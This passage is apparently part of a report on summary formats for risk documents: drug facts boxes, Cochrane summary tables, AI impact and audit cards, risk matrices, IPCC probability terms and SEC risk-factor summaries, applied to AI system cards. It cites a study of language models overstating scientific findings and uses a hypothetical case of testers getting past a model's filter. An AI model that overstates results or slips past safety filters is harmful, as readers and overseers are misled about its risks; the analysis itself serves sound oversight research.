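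The White House (2005) quoted the commission's criticism in its own defence, arguing that the president hadn't received markedly different intelligence from Congress. The commission had found that the content was similar, but the headlines and repetition differed. This is some of the best historical evidence against very short formats, but it comes from comparing documents with different purposes. Nobody gave the estimate to one group of officials and the daily briefs to another and then compared their judgements.

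### Abstracts that make a result look better

Medical researchers have run that kind of experiment with summaries of clinical trials. They call reporting "spin" when it makes a result look better than it is, for example by stressing a minor success when the trial failed on its main measure. In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues took abstracts with spin from cancer trials that showed no significant benefit on their main measure, and wrote versions without it. They randomly assigned 300 cancer researchers to read one version or the other and give ratings from 0 to 10.

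According to *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports on spin, readers of the slanted abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, but their interest in reading the full article was 0.77 points higher. The review gives the upper confidence limit for the rigour result as 0.05, but the other figures fit only −0.05, so someone apparently dropped a minus sign when summarising the result.

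The effect on perceived benefit is small, and the interval nearly reaches zero. Still, these readers were researchers in the field, and the underlying trials were the same. Full articles are often no more balanced than their abstracts, so the added interest in reading them may not be reassuring. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 heart trials without a significant main result. It found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts, though spin appeared in every section of 28% of the abstracts and only 19% of the main texts. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 35% of 71 trials on myeloma, a blood cancer, most often as optimistic wording such as "encouraging" for a result that wasn't statistically significant.

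The trial is relevant to system cards because scientists, like AI companies, usually summarise their own work. But it measured opinions about a treatment, not decisions to approve one. A regulator that checks the data may be harder to sway than someone who has only the abstract. Similarly, slanted summaries of AI models are probably a greater risk for customers and journalists than for staff who can see the test results.

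### Summaries written by language models

Language models can overstate a result even when nobody wants them to. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, "the drug reduced pain in these patients" might become "the drug reduces pain", or a finding might become a recommendation the scientists hadn't made. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the models overgeneralised even when asked to be accurate, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

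In a direct comparison, the odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for models as for people. For example, if 20% of the human summaries contained one, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

These percentages come from models available in early 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to what a model would do with a system card in December 2026. The method is still useful, and it also works on summaries written by people. A checker finds the source passage for each conclusion in the summary and compares the two for scope and certainty. In the Reactor Safety Study, this would have caught the graphs that counted only early deaths under the label "fatalities", but not the missing ranking of accident causes, because a checker who starts from the summary examines only what it includes. To find omissions, someone has to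 read the full report and list its decisive findings before seeing the summary.

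## Do short fixed formats improve judgement in controlled tests?

In most controlled tests of fixed formats, people understood more or argued better, but few of the tests checked whether they also made better decisions. A fixed format is a template that prescribes headings, fields or a maximum length, whatever the content. It makes some omissions easier to notice because the reader sees an empty field, whereas a writer can omit an awkward finding from a summary without leaving a gap. It may also help people find a fact quickly or compare systems.

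### A one-page card for AI systems

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to an AI release decision. The participants were 235 people recruited in the United States, made up of 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Everyone read about two hypothetical supermarket systems, one that recognises customers at the checkout by their faces or fingerprints and one that reads number plates in the car park. They read about one system on a one-page card and the other in a fuller report. After reading each document, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. The developers and compliance experts addressed theirs to an ethics committee, and the members of the public addressed theirs to the people who had installed the system.

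The card gives the system's purpose, its risk class under the EU's AI Act, its benefits, and its risks next to the measures that reduce them. It also lists the data and models the system uses. Across all participants, emails averaged 3.33 out of 5 with the card and 2.12 with the report. Participants also finished sooner with the card, and most preferred it.

| Group | Quality with card | Quality with report | Time with card | Time with report | Preferred the card |
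|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s | 58% |
| Public | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s | 70% |

A gain of 1.2 points on a five-point scale is large, but its meaning depends on how the emails were scored. Two of the study's authors rated them without knowing which document each writer had used, and they agreed 85% of the time. Their scoring criteria covered much the same things as the card. To score 3, an email had to explain what the system was for, make a clear recommendation, and name at least two risks and two measures tied to specific risks. The card lists risks and measures side by side, so people using it could meet most of these conditions by copying, while those using the report had to find the same items in longer text.

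The scoring didn't count any recommendation as wrong, so two people could reach opposite conclusions about the same checkout system and both score 5. The experiment therefore measured how well people argued from a document, which is useful to know about staff who write decision memos. It can't show whether the card would have led an ethics committee to the right answer.

The card also contained every important fact in the report, because Bogucka and colleagues wrote the report to mirror the card in more descriptive language. In the arithmetic of partial reading, the chance that the summary includes the decisive finding is then 1, and such a summary is bound to do well. One developer was still uneasy and wrote that "there may be something missing in the big picture". The report was short, too, since people read it and wrote their emails in under ten minutes on average. A short version of a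 300-page system card could save readers much more time, but it would also have to leave out much more. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace detailed reports where someone has to prove compliance.

Length may affect trust differently from understanding. In 2023 Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of a model card. According to Bogucka and colleagues, people found the longer versions harder to understand and interpret, but the short version slightly reduced their trust in the AI. Lower trust is a drawback only if the AI is trustworthy. People are also poor judges of how well they understand a document. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 21 empirical studies and found mixed support for the benefits that designers of AI documentation expect. In one of those studies, non-technical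 staff used a model's documentation to assess its risks, and a significant proportion could not correctly say what the model was for.

### One more field

In April 2026, Erlei, Cau and colleagues published *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, an experiment in which 330 people made 30 judgements each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a photograph of skin showed signs of cancer. Each question had a right answer, and participants were paid for correct answers. They could answer a question themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

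Some people saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's test accuracy, and one group saw both its accuracy and the quality of the data behind it. Every good system had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose poor data made them fail outside the tests. The table shows the share of delegated questions that went to bad systems.

| Bad systems out of ten | Names only | With accuracy | With accuracy and data quality |
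|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| 6 | 57% | 35% | Not tested |
| 9 | 92% | 85% | 8% |

The accuracy score helped a great deal when bad systems were rare. When nine of the ten systems were bad, three of those nine had high scores, as did the one good system, so picking at random among the high scorers would mean choosing a bad one 75% of the time. People who saw the score did slightly worse than that, and they did not earn significantly more than people who saw only names. With the data-quality field, people got about three more questions right in every ten than people who saw only names.

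Erlei and colleagues show that a short format can fail because it lacks one field. They varied the fields but not the length, so their result isn't evidence for short documents over long ones. A system card's benchmark scores resemble the accuracy score, and its evidence on whether the model behaves differently during tests resembles the data-quality field. A one-page card with only the scores would be easy to read but could still mislead most of its readers.

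The best-informed group could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but even they delegated only 58% of the questions and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. Possible reasons, which no template removes, include overconfidence in their own judgement and a wish to stay in control.

### The drug facts box

Medical researchers have tested fixed formats for longer. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth developed the drug facts box, which the medical school's magazine, Dartmouth Medicine, compares to the nutrition table on packaged food. The box shows what happened to people in clinical trials who took the drug and to those who didn't, and lists the most common side effects. WNYC's radio report on the box, *How Well Does A Drug Work*, gives the example of the sleeping pill Lunesta. People who took it fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for people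 who took a sugar pill, and slept 37 minutes longer.

In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box, one with advertisements for heartburn drugs and one with advertisements for heart drugs. The trials had 231 and 219 participants, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. Each participant saw advertisements for two drugs, with either the usual fine print, known as the brief summary, or a facts box. KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers* reports that the boxes also named alternative treatments and the year of approval.

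One of the heartburn drugs worked much better than the other and had similar side effects, and WNYC quotes the researchers as calling it the "objectively better drug". Of the people with the box, 68% chose it, compared with 31% of those without the box. In the heart trial, 72% of people with the box could say how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those without it.

These are among the largest effects in research on risk documents, but the box added information as well as changing the format. Dartmouth Medicine described drug advertisements as having "huge laundry lists of side effects" and little data, so people given the fine print had to guess how well the drugs worked. HCPLive, a news site for doctors, reports the researchers' complaint that neither the regulator's guidance nor the law dealt with routinely giving such figures. The trials are strong evidence for putting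 the decisive numbers on the page, but weaker evidence that a box works better than a longer document containing the same numbers. Nearly a third of the people who had the box still chose the worse heartburn drug.

An earlier test gave 274 volunteers a box for tamoxifen, which helps to prevent breast cancer. Dartmouth Medicine reports that 89% correctly found the percentage of women on the drug who had blood clots in the legs or lungs, while 71% could work out the difference in breast cancer rates between women who took the drug and women who took a placebo. The volunteers found it easier to read a number than to subtract one from another, so a format that prints the difference would probably help.

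The comparison with a placebo matters for side effects too. If 12% of people on a drug and 10% of people on a placebo have headaches, the drug accounts for about a sixth of the headaches among people taking it, but a leaflet that gives only the 12% makes it look responsible for all of them. *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects* compared a standard leaflet with a drug facts box, a box with reading instructions, and an ordinary narrative that included numbers. It tested whether people understood how often side effects occurred and how many of them the drug caused. According to its title, the alternatives improved understanding. One of them was continuous prose, which suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to the table comes from the numbers.

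*Words or numbers* isolates that factor better because it combines ten randomised studies in which leaflets differed only in whether they gave the frequency of side effects in words or numbers. People who read words such as "common" and "rare" tended to overestimate the risks. In official European usage, a side effect is common if it affects at least one person in a hundred, but an ordinary reader may imagine something closer to one in two.

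A facts box can report only outcomes that have been measured. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the cancer drug bevacizumab, which the US regulator approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because of a modest effect on tumour growth. A later trial did not show that the drug extended women's lives, and the drug exposed them to life-threatening side effects. The regulator revoked the approval in 2011. A facts box from 2008 could have given the tumour figures accurately and still left readers to assume that the women would live longer. To prevent this, the format would need a survival line that the author had to complete even if the answer was "not known".

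### A column for certainty

Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence use a table with such lines. Each review gathers the trials on one question and can run to more than a hundred pages. Its summary-of-findings table covers up to seven outcomes that matter to patients, including harms. An important outcome should stay in the table even if no trial measured it. The figures below are for an invented drug that prevents strokes.

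| Outcome over five years | Without the drug | With the drug (95% confidence interval) | Relative risk | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 50 per 1,000 | 40 per 1,000 (33 to 49) | 0.80 | 9,000 people in 4 trials | Moderate: two trials lost track of many patients |
| Serious bleeding | 10 per 1,000 | 15 per 1,000 (9 to 24) | 1.50 | 6,000 people in 3 trials | Low: few cases, and patients younger than usual |
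| Living independently | Not measured | Not measured | Not known | No trials | Not known |

A publicist could truthfully write in a press release that this drug cuts strokes by 20%. The table shows that this means ten fewer strokes per 1,000 people, probably with some extra bleeding. The effect on bleeding could be anything from 14 more bleeds to slightly fewer. A doctor can see from the last row that nobody knows whether the drug helps people keep living at home.

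The most unusual field is the certainty column, where reviewers must grade the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the grade if the trials had design flaws, had conflicting results, studied different patients or outcomes from the ones in question, or had too few cases. They also lower it if they suspect that unfavourable trials remain unpublished. They must give their reasons, so a reader can dispute a grade without repeating the whole review.

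In 2010 Sarah Rosenbaum, Claire Glenton and Andrew Oxman published two small trials of these tables. In one, 33 people at a Cochrane meeting received a review with or without the table and answered questions about its results. On one question, 93% of those with the table were right, compared with 44% of those without it. On another the figures were 87% and 11%. People took an average of 90 seconds to find key information with the table and four minutes without it.

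Everyone in that trial had the full review, so it tested the effect of adding a short table to a long document. That is closer to a system card with a good front page than to a card that replaces the report. But the trial had only 33 participants, and people at a Cochrane meeting are more used to such documents than most officials are. Participants also only had to find results that the review stated openly, whereas the reviewers of the BMJ's doctored papers had to notice flaws.

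Alonso Carrasco-Labra and colleagues later compared the standard table with a redesigned version in a trial of 290 people who used systematic reviews. The redesign made little or no difference on five of the seven comprehension questions. On the other two, about the difference in risk and the certainty of the evidence, the share of correct answers was more than 60 percentage points higher with the redesign. Both tables were short and included a certainty rating, but many people misread the rating in the standard design, so requiring the field did not ensure that readers understood it.

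### Understanding and decisions

Studies of policymakers are more relevant to release decisions, because policymakers have to weigh evidence against costs and other people's wishes. In 2016 Jennifer Petkovic and colleagues reviewed six studies of evidence summaries for health policymakers and managers. The two randomised trials that measured the use of evidence in decisions found that summaries made little or no difference to it. Readers thought summaries were slightly easier to understand than full reviews, but there was little or no difference in what they knew or believed afterwards.

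A trial in Kenya, published in 2013, had a similar result. Health professionals preparing guidelines on newborn care received full reviews, either alone or with a summary at the front. A narrative summary made the quality of the evidence seem clearer and more accessible, but neither it nor a summary-of-findings table led to more correct answers to the main clinical questions.

Results from Canada were more encouraging. Maureen Dobbins and colleagues randomly assigned 108 public health departments to different kinds of support, including short messages that matched research findings to each department's work. The support had no significant effect on how far departments based their decisions on research overall, but those that received the messages adopted more of the policies and programmes that the evidence favoured. Unlike a general summary, the messages told people what the research meant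 for a choice they already faced.

We should expect even a good summary to have only a small effect on decisions. Suppose a summary raises the share of officials who understand a key fact from 40% to 80%, but the fact would change only one decision in ten. The summary then changes only 4% of decisions (0.4 × 0.1). A trial would need about 2,400 officials in each group to reliably detect a shift from 50% to 54% in the share making a given decision. The policy trials were far smaller, so they can't rule out an effect of this size, and 4% of decisions could include some with very serious consequences. In experiments, short prospectuses similarly saved fund investors time but had little effect on which funds they chose.

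### What the better formats have in common

The drug facts box and Cochrane's summary-of-findings table both cover a narrow choice, usually between one treatment and another or none. Both give the main outcomes as numbers with a comparison, and the Cochrane table also requires a statement of certainty. The people who complete them don't sell the drug. Schwartz and Woloshin worked from the regulator's data, and Cochrane doesn't let drug companies pay for its reviews.

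Most trials changed several features at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The evidence is strongest for using numbers, because the leaflet studies varied only that. Erlei and colleagues' experiment supports including the right fields, and Carrasco-Labra's trial supports making certainty easy to read. None of these trials compared a form completed by a seller with the same form completed by an outsider. The researchers behind the AI impact card had a stake in the card but not in the imaginary supermarkets. The card had no field for certainty, and its examples gave each model's accuracy as a single percentage.

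A fixed format could still have helped the hypothetical testers who got past a model's filter three times in forty attempts. Their row would give the success rate with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 20%, and a certainty grade with reasons. Having tested for only two days would be an obvious reason for a low grade. The team could no longer drop the tester's suspicion merely because the others disagreed, although they could still grade the certainty "high" and give poor reasons for it.

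An AI model is harder to summarise in a table than a heartburn drug. It has thousands of uses, and there may be no placebo to compare it with. A detail that is irrelevant to most uses can be decisive for one. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of timestamps in patient records, which matter a great deal to a model that predicts health over time but little to one that sorts patients into broad groups. They favour starting with a concise document and asking its users what is missing. They also warn that staff often copy text from earlier projects, so a completed field doesn't prove that anyone thought about it.

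The greatest difference from the medical trials is that an AI company usually completes its own form. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fixed format for reporting tests of AI models that would make such self-reporting easier to judge. The format includes the assumptions and limits of each test, the testers' access to the model, and how the testers were chosen and paid. Staufer, Yang and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive), without judging how good the tests were. Limitations averaged 1.30 and the scope of the tests 1.25, but assumptions averaged 0.56 and access 0.35. The category covering how testers were chosen and paid averaged 0.15, and 17 of the 20 reports scored zero on it.

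## Can a rating, a coloured grid or a number carry the uncertainty?

The people who decide often see less about each risk than a one-page form would give them, perhaps only a word, a coloured cell or a number. These help to sort a long list of risks, but they usually leave out the uncertainty, and a coloured grid can also rank risks in the wrong order.

### Likelihood by severity

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Someone estimates both for each risk, and the cell where they meet gives its colour or rating, usually from green for low to red for high. Organisations use matrices in fields as different as counterterrorism and road building, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. It showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly rank only a small fraction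 of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. Many very different risks get the same rating, and some smaller risks are rated above larger ones.

This happens even in a four-cell grid. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the grid divides each at 0.5, and the size of a risk is likelihood times severity.

| | Severity up to 0.5 | Severity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
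| Likelihood above 0.5 | Medium | High |
| Likelihood up to 0.5 | Low | Medium |

A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 falls in the low cell, and the product of the two values is 0.24. A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.01 falls in a medium cell, even though its product is 0.0051, about 47 times smaller.

Moving the borders between cells or adding more cells can't remove such errors. A risk's size is its likelihood multiplied by its severity, so risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards. The borders are horizontal or vertical and can't follow that curve, so some risks just inside a lower-rated cell are larger than some just across the border.

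Cox also set three conditions that a grid can still meet, as *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late blog, 2009) explains. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A risk that gradually becomes more likely and more severe must pass through another colour between green and red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the extremes. With three colours on a three-by-three grid, only one pattern meets all three conditions. The least likely row and the least severe column are green, the most likely and most severe cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

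This means the least likely risks are green however severe they are. A catastrophe with a severity of 1 and a likelihood of 0.3 would be green, while a risk with 0.4 for both would be yellow, even though severity times likelihood is nearly twice as large for the catastrophe (0.30 against 0.16). AI companies' risk reports are mainly about unlikely catastrophes, so even a grid that follows Cox's rules is a poor way to summarise these risks.

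### Worse than a coin toss

The errors are most serious when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe risks are less likely. For example, suppose the two always add up to 0.75. On the four-cell grid, a low-rated risk then has a likelihood and a severity between 0.25 and 0.5, so their product is at least 0.125. A medium-rated risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so their product is less than 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one. Someone who used the ratings to choose the larger of a medium and a low risk would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

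Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated in many real lists of risks, because organisations have already worked to make the severe hazards rare. They tried a larger grid on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood in Canada. The correlation was strongly negative (−0.81), yet no infection rated medium had a lower risk than one rated low. The grid did give the same low rating to infections whose risks differed by a factor of about a thousand. Ranking errors appeared only when they added invented infections that fitted the same pattern. One of these was rated medium with a risk of 0.21, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated low. This error can therefore arise with realistic data, but the test gives no reason to expect it in every list.

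### What matrices are good for

Many risk matrices use scales on which each band is ten times the one before. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* points out that the risks within a single cell can then differ by a factor of 100. It recommends using a matrix for a first coarse sort and warns against using one to check whether a system meets a numerical safety target, or as the only method for complex or very serious risks.

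The guidance also describes two ways to get a better colour without making anything safer. Experts who know the grid may consciously or unconsciously choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. They can also split one risk into several. If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident each year, a team could list ten causes with a 1 in 10,000 chance each, and every entry would drop by one band. An AI company could do the same by rating a model's help with ten kinds of cyberattack separately, and the matrix would not show the combined risk.

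Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks most of them matter only when people use a matrix alone. Talbot helped build a commercial risk-assessment tool, so he has an interest in the question. He argues that a matrix starts a useful discussion and directs attention to the top of the list, where it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth. In his example, a team assesses the chance that someone slips on water from a leaking kitchen pipe. The team first rates the risk "very low". It then finds more than seven such incidents in ten years of records, considers the consequences more fully and raises the rating to "low". The discussion improved the estimate, but neither rating shows that a plumber could fix the pipe cheaply.

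This is a good defence of matrices for deciding which of 200 risks to examine first. It is weaker for a release decision, which may depend on whether one risk is just above or just below what the company will accept. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, adds that a matrix leaves out how much the decision-maker minds each outcome. In a US Army matrix he reproduces, a catastrophe that almost never happens and a marginal loss that is highly likely both score 2.8. Someone chose the weights that make them equal, and Wall could find no explanation for them. If the decision-maker didn't set the scores and colours, whoever did has already made part of the decision.

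### Experiments with the design of the grid

People may misread a matrix even when it puts risks in the right cells. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised experiments with members of the British public. Participants saw one or two flood risks, either on a grid or in a short text, and answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures reduced a likelihood more.

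In the first experiment, with 1,426 people, the average score was 7.6 with a standard matrix and 7.2 with text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a grid whose cells grew with the size of the risk, the average was 7.75, slightly better than with text.

The labels made much more difference. In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, each level on the scales was five times the one before, and everyone was told so. People who saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 7.6 correct answers, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4. The benefit remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions whose answers could be read straight off the labels. The gain didn't require a grid, since people given text with the 1-to-625 labels and a separate key averaged 10.9, compared with 10.3 for the standard grid with the same labels and key. People did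 worse with text than with the grids when the explanation was worked into the sentences instead.

The experiments showed people only one or two risks, so they didn't test the main advantage of a matrix, which is showing many risks at once. They also measured understanding rather than the quality of real decisions. Still, people got fewer than half of the comparisons right with the usual labels, which is a poor result for a tool meant for comparing risks.

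Colour may introduce its own bias. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by the researcher Sutherland, reports that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and that this bias was strongest among those who were good with numbers. She advises against colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. In a release decision, the same bias could lead a team to work on a risk just above a colour border even when the same effort would reduce a larger risk by more.

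### What people understand by "unlikely"

A verbal rating avoids the problems caused by a grid's layout, but readers have to guess what the word means. For example, when Anthropic changed a rating from "very low" to "low", readers could tell from the words alone that the assessed risk had risen, but not whether it had doubled or grown tenfold.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to solve this by defining its terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked 223 people from a university community in Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors meant. Some people saw only the words, some could also open the panel's table of definitions, and the others saw a numerical range beside each term in the sentence.

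| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate without a range in the sentence | Median estimate with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the numerical ranges, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Including the ranges in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the official definitions from 53% to 41%. Even with a figure of 10% or less beside "very unlikely", more than half of the readers gave a higher number.

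Some of the confusion may come from double negatives. Two of the three sentences with "unlikely" and one of the three with "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent. But the pattern held in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, which *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised for the panel. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting ranges beside the words helped, and also made readers in different languages agree more closely.

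The definitions may be part of the problem. When the researchers set new boundaries to match how Americans ordinarily use the four terms, about 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the panel's boundaries. If a company defines "very low" as less than one in a million, only readers who look up the definition and remember it will know what the company means.

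N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft one of the panel's summaries, saw no need for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that he thought policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms because none "raised any serious objection". That is weak evidence, since people who misread a word usually don't know it, a problem Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication".

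These misreadings don't always favour the company that wrote the summary, because vague words can frighten people as well as reassure them. If the company writes "very unlikely" and means 2%, a reader who takes it to mean 17% will think the risk is more than eight times what the company meant.

### Do numbers help, and do they cost trust?

A single number is clearer than a word, but it can hide just as much uncertainty. Suppose two teams each report that a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of test prompts. One team saw 100 such answers in 10,000 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. The other saw one in only 100 attempts, so its interval runs from almost zero to more than 5%. Neither interval accounts for attacks that the team didn't think of.

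Stated uncertainty can improve decisions, at least in simple tasks. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published three experiments in which people played the manager of a road maintenance company, deciding on cold nights whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw the uncertainty in it. Those who saw the uncertainty made better decisions overall, about both when to salt and when to save the money, and they trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act, and seeing the uncertainty reduced this reluctance.

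In an invented example, salting the roads costs $1,000 and the penalty if they freeze unsalted is $6,000, so a manager should salt whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. A forecast of 1°C alone suggests that the roads will be fine. If the forecast also gives a 30% chance of freezing, the expected penalty without salt is $1,800, so salting is worthwhile. The word "unlikely" could describe either a 30% or a 5% chance, but the manager should salt at 30% and not at 5%.

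Deciding whether to release an AI model is harder than the decisions in the experiments, where managers knew their costs and made the same kind of choice many times. The people who release a model may have no record from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and a made-up number would look better than a word without being any better. A printed range can be wrong too. Reviewers of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study judged its error margins far too narrow.

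Organisations may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty in facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of that drop came from verbal statements of uncertainty, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust. The experiments mainly tested facts about the world rather than a company's claims about its own product, so an AI developer could lose more trust.

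### A line that someone can check

One line can carry a useful amount of uncertainty if it names an event, a period, a range, a basis and the evidence that would change the estimate. For the hypothetical filter that testers got past three times in forty attempts, it might read:

*Within 90 days of release, there is a 10% to 40% chance that an outsider publishes a method that gets past the filter in more than half of attempts. Basis: three successes in forty attempts over two days, and one such failure among our last five filters. If outside specialists spend a week without finding such a method, we will lower the estimate to under 10%.*

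A risk estimate has to describe the event clearly enough for two people to agree on whether it happened. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current, where readers could disagree about what counts as large or abrupt as well as about the probability. Readers could also disagree about what counts as failure in "the filter fails".

The time period a probability covers matters because a 1% chance per year grows to almost 10% over ten years. Talbot lists the lack of a time period among the weaknesses of risk matrices. The width of a probability range should depend on the evidence, so two risks may both be "unlikely" while one has a range of 10% to 15% and the other 5% to 30%. The Ministry of Defence suggests showing these ranges as error bars on a matrix, but *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* notes that researchers have paid relatively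 little attention to how such diagrams should show uncertainty.

The reader can see from the basis what kind of doubt remains. Two days of testing is a reason to test for longer, but more of the same tests may not fix a poor understanding of how attackers work. When Mowshowitz wrote about Anthropic's biology threshold, he asked what result would have changed the company's mind. The last sentence of the example answers that question, which also makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away afterwards.

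If a company publishes many such lines, outsiders can check its calibration against the record of outcomes. A catastrophe that has never happened gives no such record. For those risks, the company can estimate the chance of an earlier, less harmful event that would make the catastrophe more likely, such as someone publishing a way past the filter.

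## What happened when regulators required short summaries or capped page counts?

Several regulators have required companies or their own staff to be brief, and the results show how people write when a court may later read the document. Large US companies mostly took the legally safe option. Some shortened their lists of risks enough to avoid having to summarise them, and most of those that did write a summary filled it with sub-headings from the full list.

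### Two pages of bullet points

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to include a section on "risk factors", the reasons an investor might lose money on their shares, in their annual reports. Smaller companies can leave the section out, according to the SEC's compliance guide *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chair, was a commissioner when it extended the requirement from prospectuses to annual reports in 2005. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*, he recalls that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section is now one of the longest in the average report.

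In 2020 the SEC adopted a rule to make risk factor sections easier to use. A company whose risk factors run past 15 pages must put a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report, written as concise bulleted or numbered statements. The full section can still be any length. The SEC had asked in 1997 whether to cap the section itself, but decided against a cap. When it later consulted on its disclosure rules, respondents blamed the growing length on companies' fear that investors would sue over any risk left out.

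The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, wanted every company to write a summary, and the campaign group Better Markets wanted a threshold below 15 pages, based on tests with investors. Opponents worried that investors would read only the summary. Some companies disliked picking out their "principal" risks, because that meant ranking them. The SEC answered that a summary would help investors find their way through a long section. It also predicted that some companies would shorten their sections to avoid writing one.

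In *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules*, Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi examined the first round of reports under the rule from 439 S&P 500 companies. The average risk section grew from about 12 pages to about 13, and 79% of companies added pages. The summaries themselves accounted for part of the increase, but the average was still over 12.5 pages without them. The Covid-19 pandemic also contributed by giving every company a new risk to describe, so it is impossible to tell whether the sections would have grown even more without the rule.

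The SEC had estimated that about 40% of filers would exceed 15 pages, but only 19% of these S&P 500 companies did. The estimate covered all filers, while the S&P 500 includes only large ones, so the gap is not a measure of avoidance. Thirty-two companies went from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer. If all of them had stayed above 15, the share would have been about 26%, so avoidance could account for only about a third of the gap.

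The summaries averaged a page and a half. Most were effectively tables of contents, repeating all or nearly all of the company's sub-headings, often word for word and in the original order. The average company described about 31 risks, and only 21 companies put theirs in order of priority or listed fewer than half of them in the summary.

The summaries of the Reactor Safety Study and the Iraq estimate failed by omitting information, but this one omits almost nothing. If one of the 31 risks is decisive, the summary lists it, but nothing distinguishes it from the other 30, so readers learn very little about what worries management most.

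### Staying under fifteen pages

Dain Donelson, Christian Hutzler and two other accounting professors found that companies whose sections had been slightly longer than 15 pages shortened them to slightly less. Thirty-two companies, or 7% of the S&P 500 sample, appear to have done so to avoid the summary, though some may have had other reasons to cut. Together they were worth more than $2.6 trillion in 2021, equal to about 8% of the value of the S&P 500. A few giant companies could account for most of that total, so the number of companies is a better guide to how common the practice was.

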